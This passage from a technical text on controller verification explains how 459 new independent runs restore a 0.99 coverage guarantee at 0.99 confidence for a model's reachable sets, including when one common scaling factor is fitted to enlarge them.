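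Once training has ended, the engineer can restore a statistical guarantee with new recordings. If the controller and the model stay fixed, no scaling factors have to be fitted, so the calculation from the start of this section applies. If the model's reachable sets contain all of 459 new independent runs of the final controller, the model's coverage for that controller is at least 0.99 with a confidence of 0.99. If any run leaves the sets, the engineer has to accept a lower coverage or enlarge the sets. Enlarging them all by a common factor requires fitting one scaling factor, but the 459 runs still guarantee a coverage of 0.99 at the same confidence, provided the engineer planned this correction before looking at the recordings.
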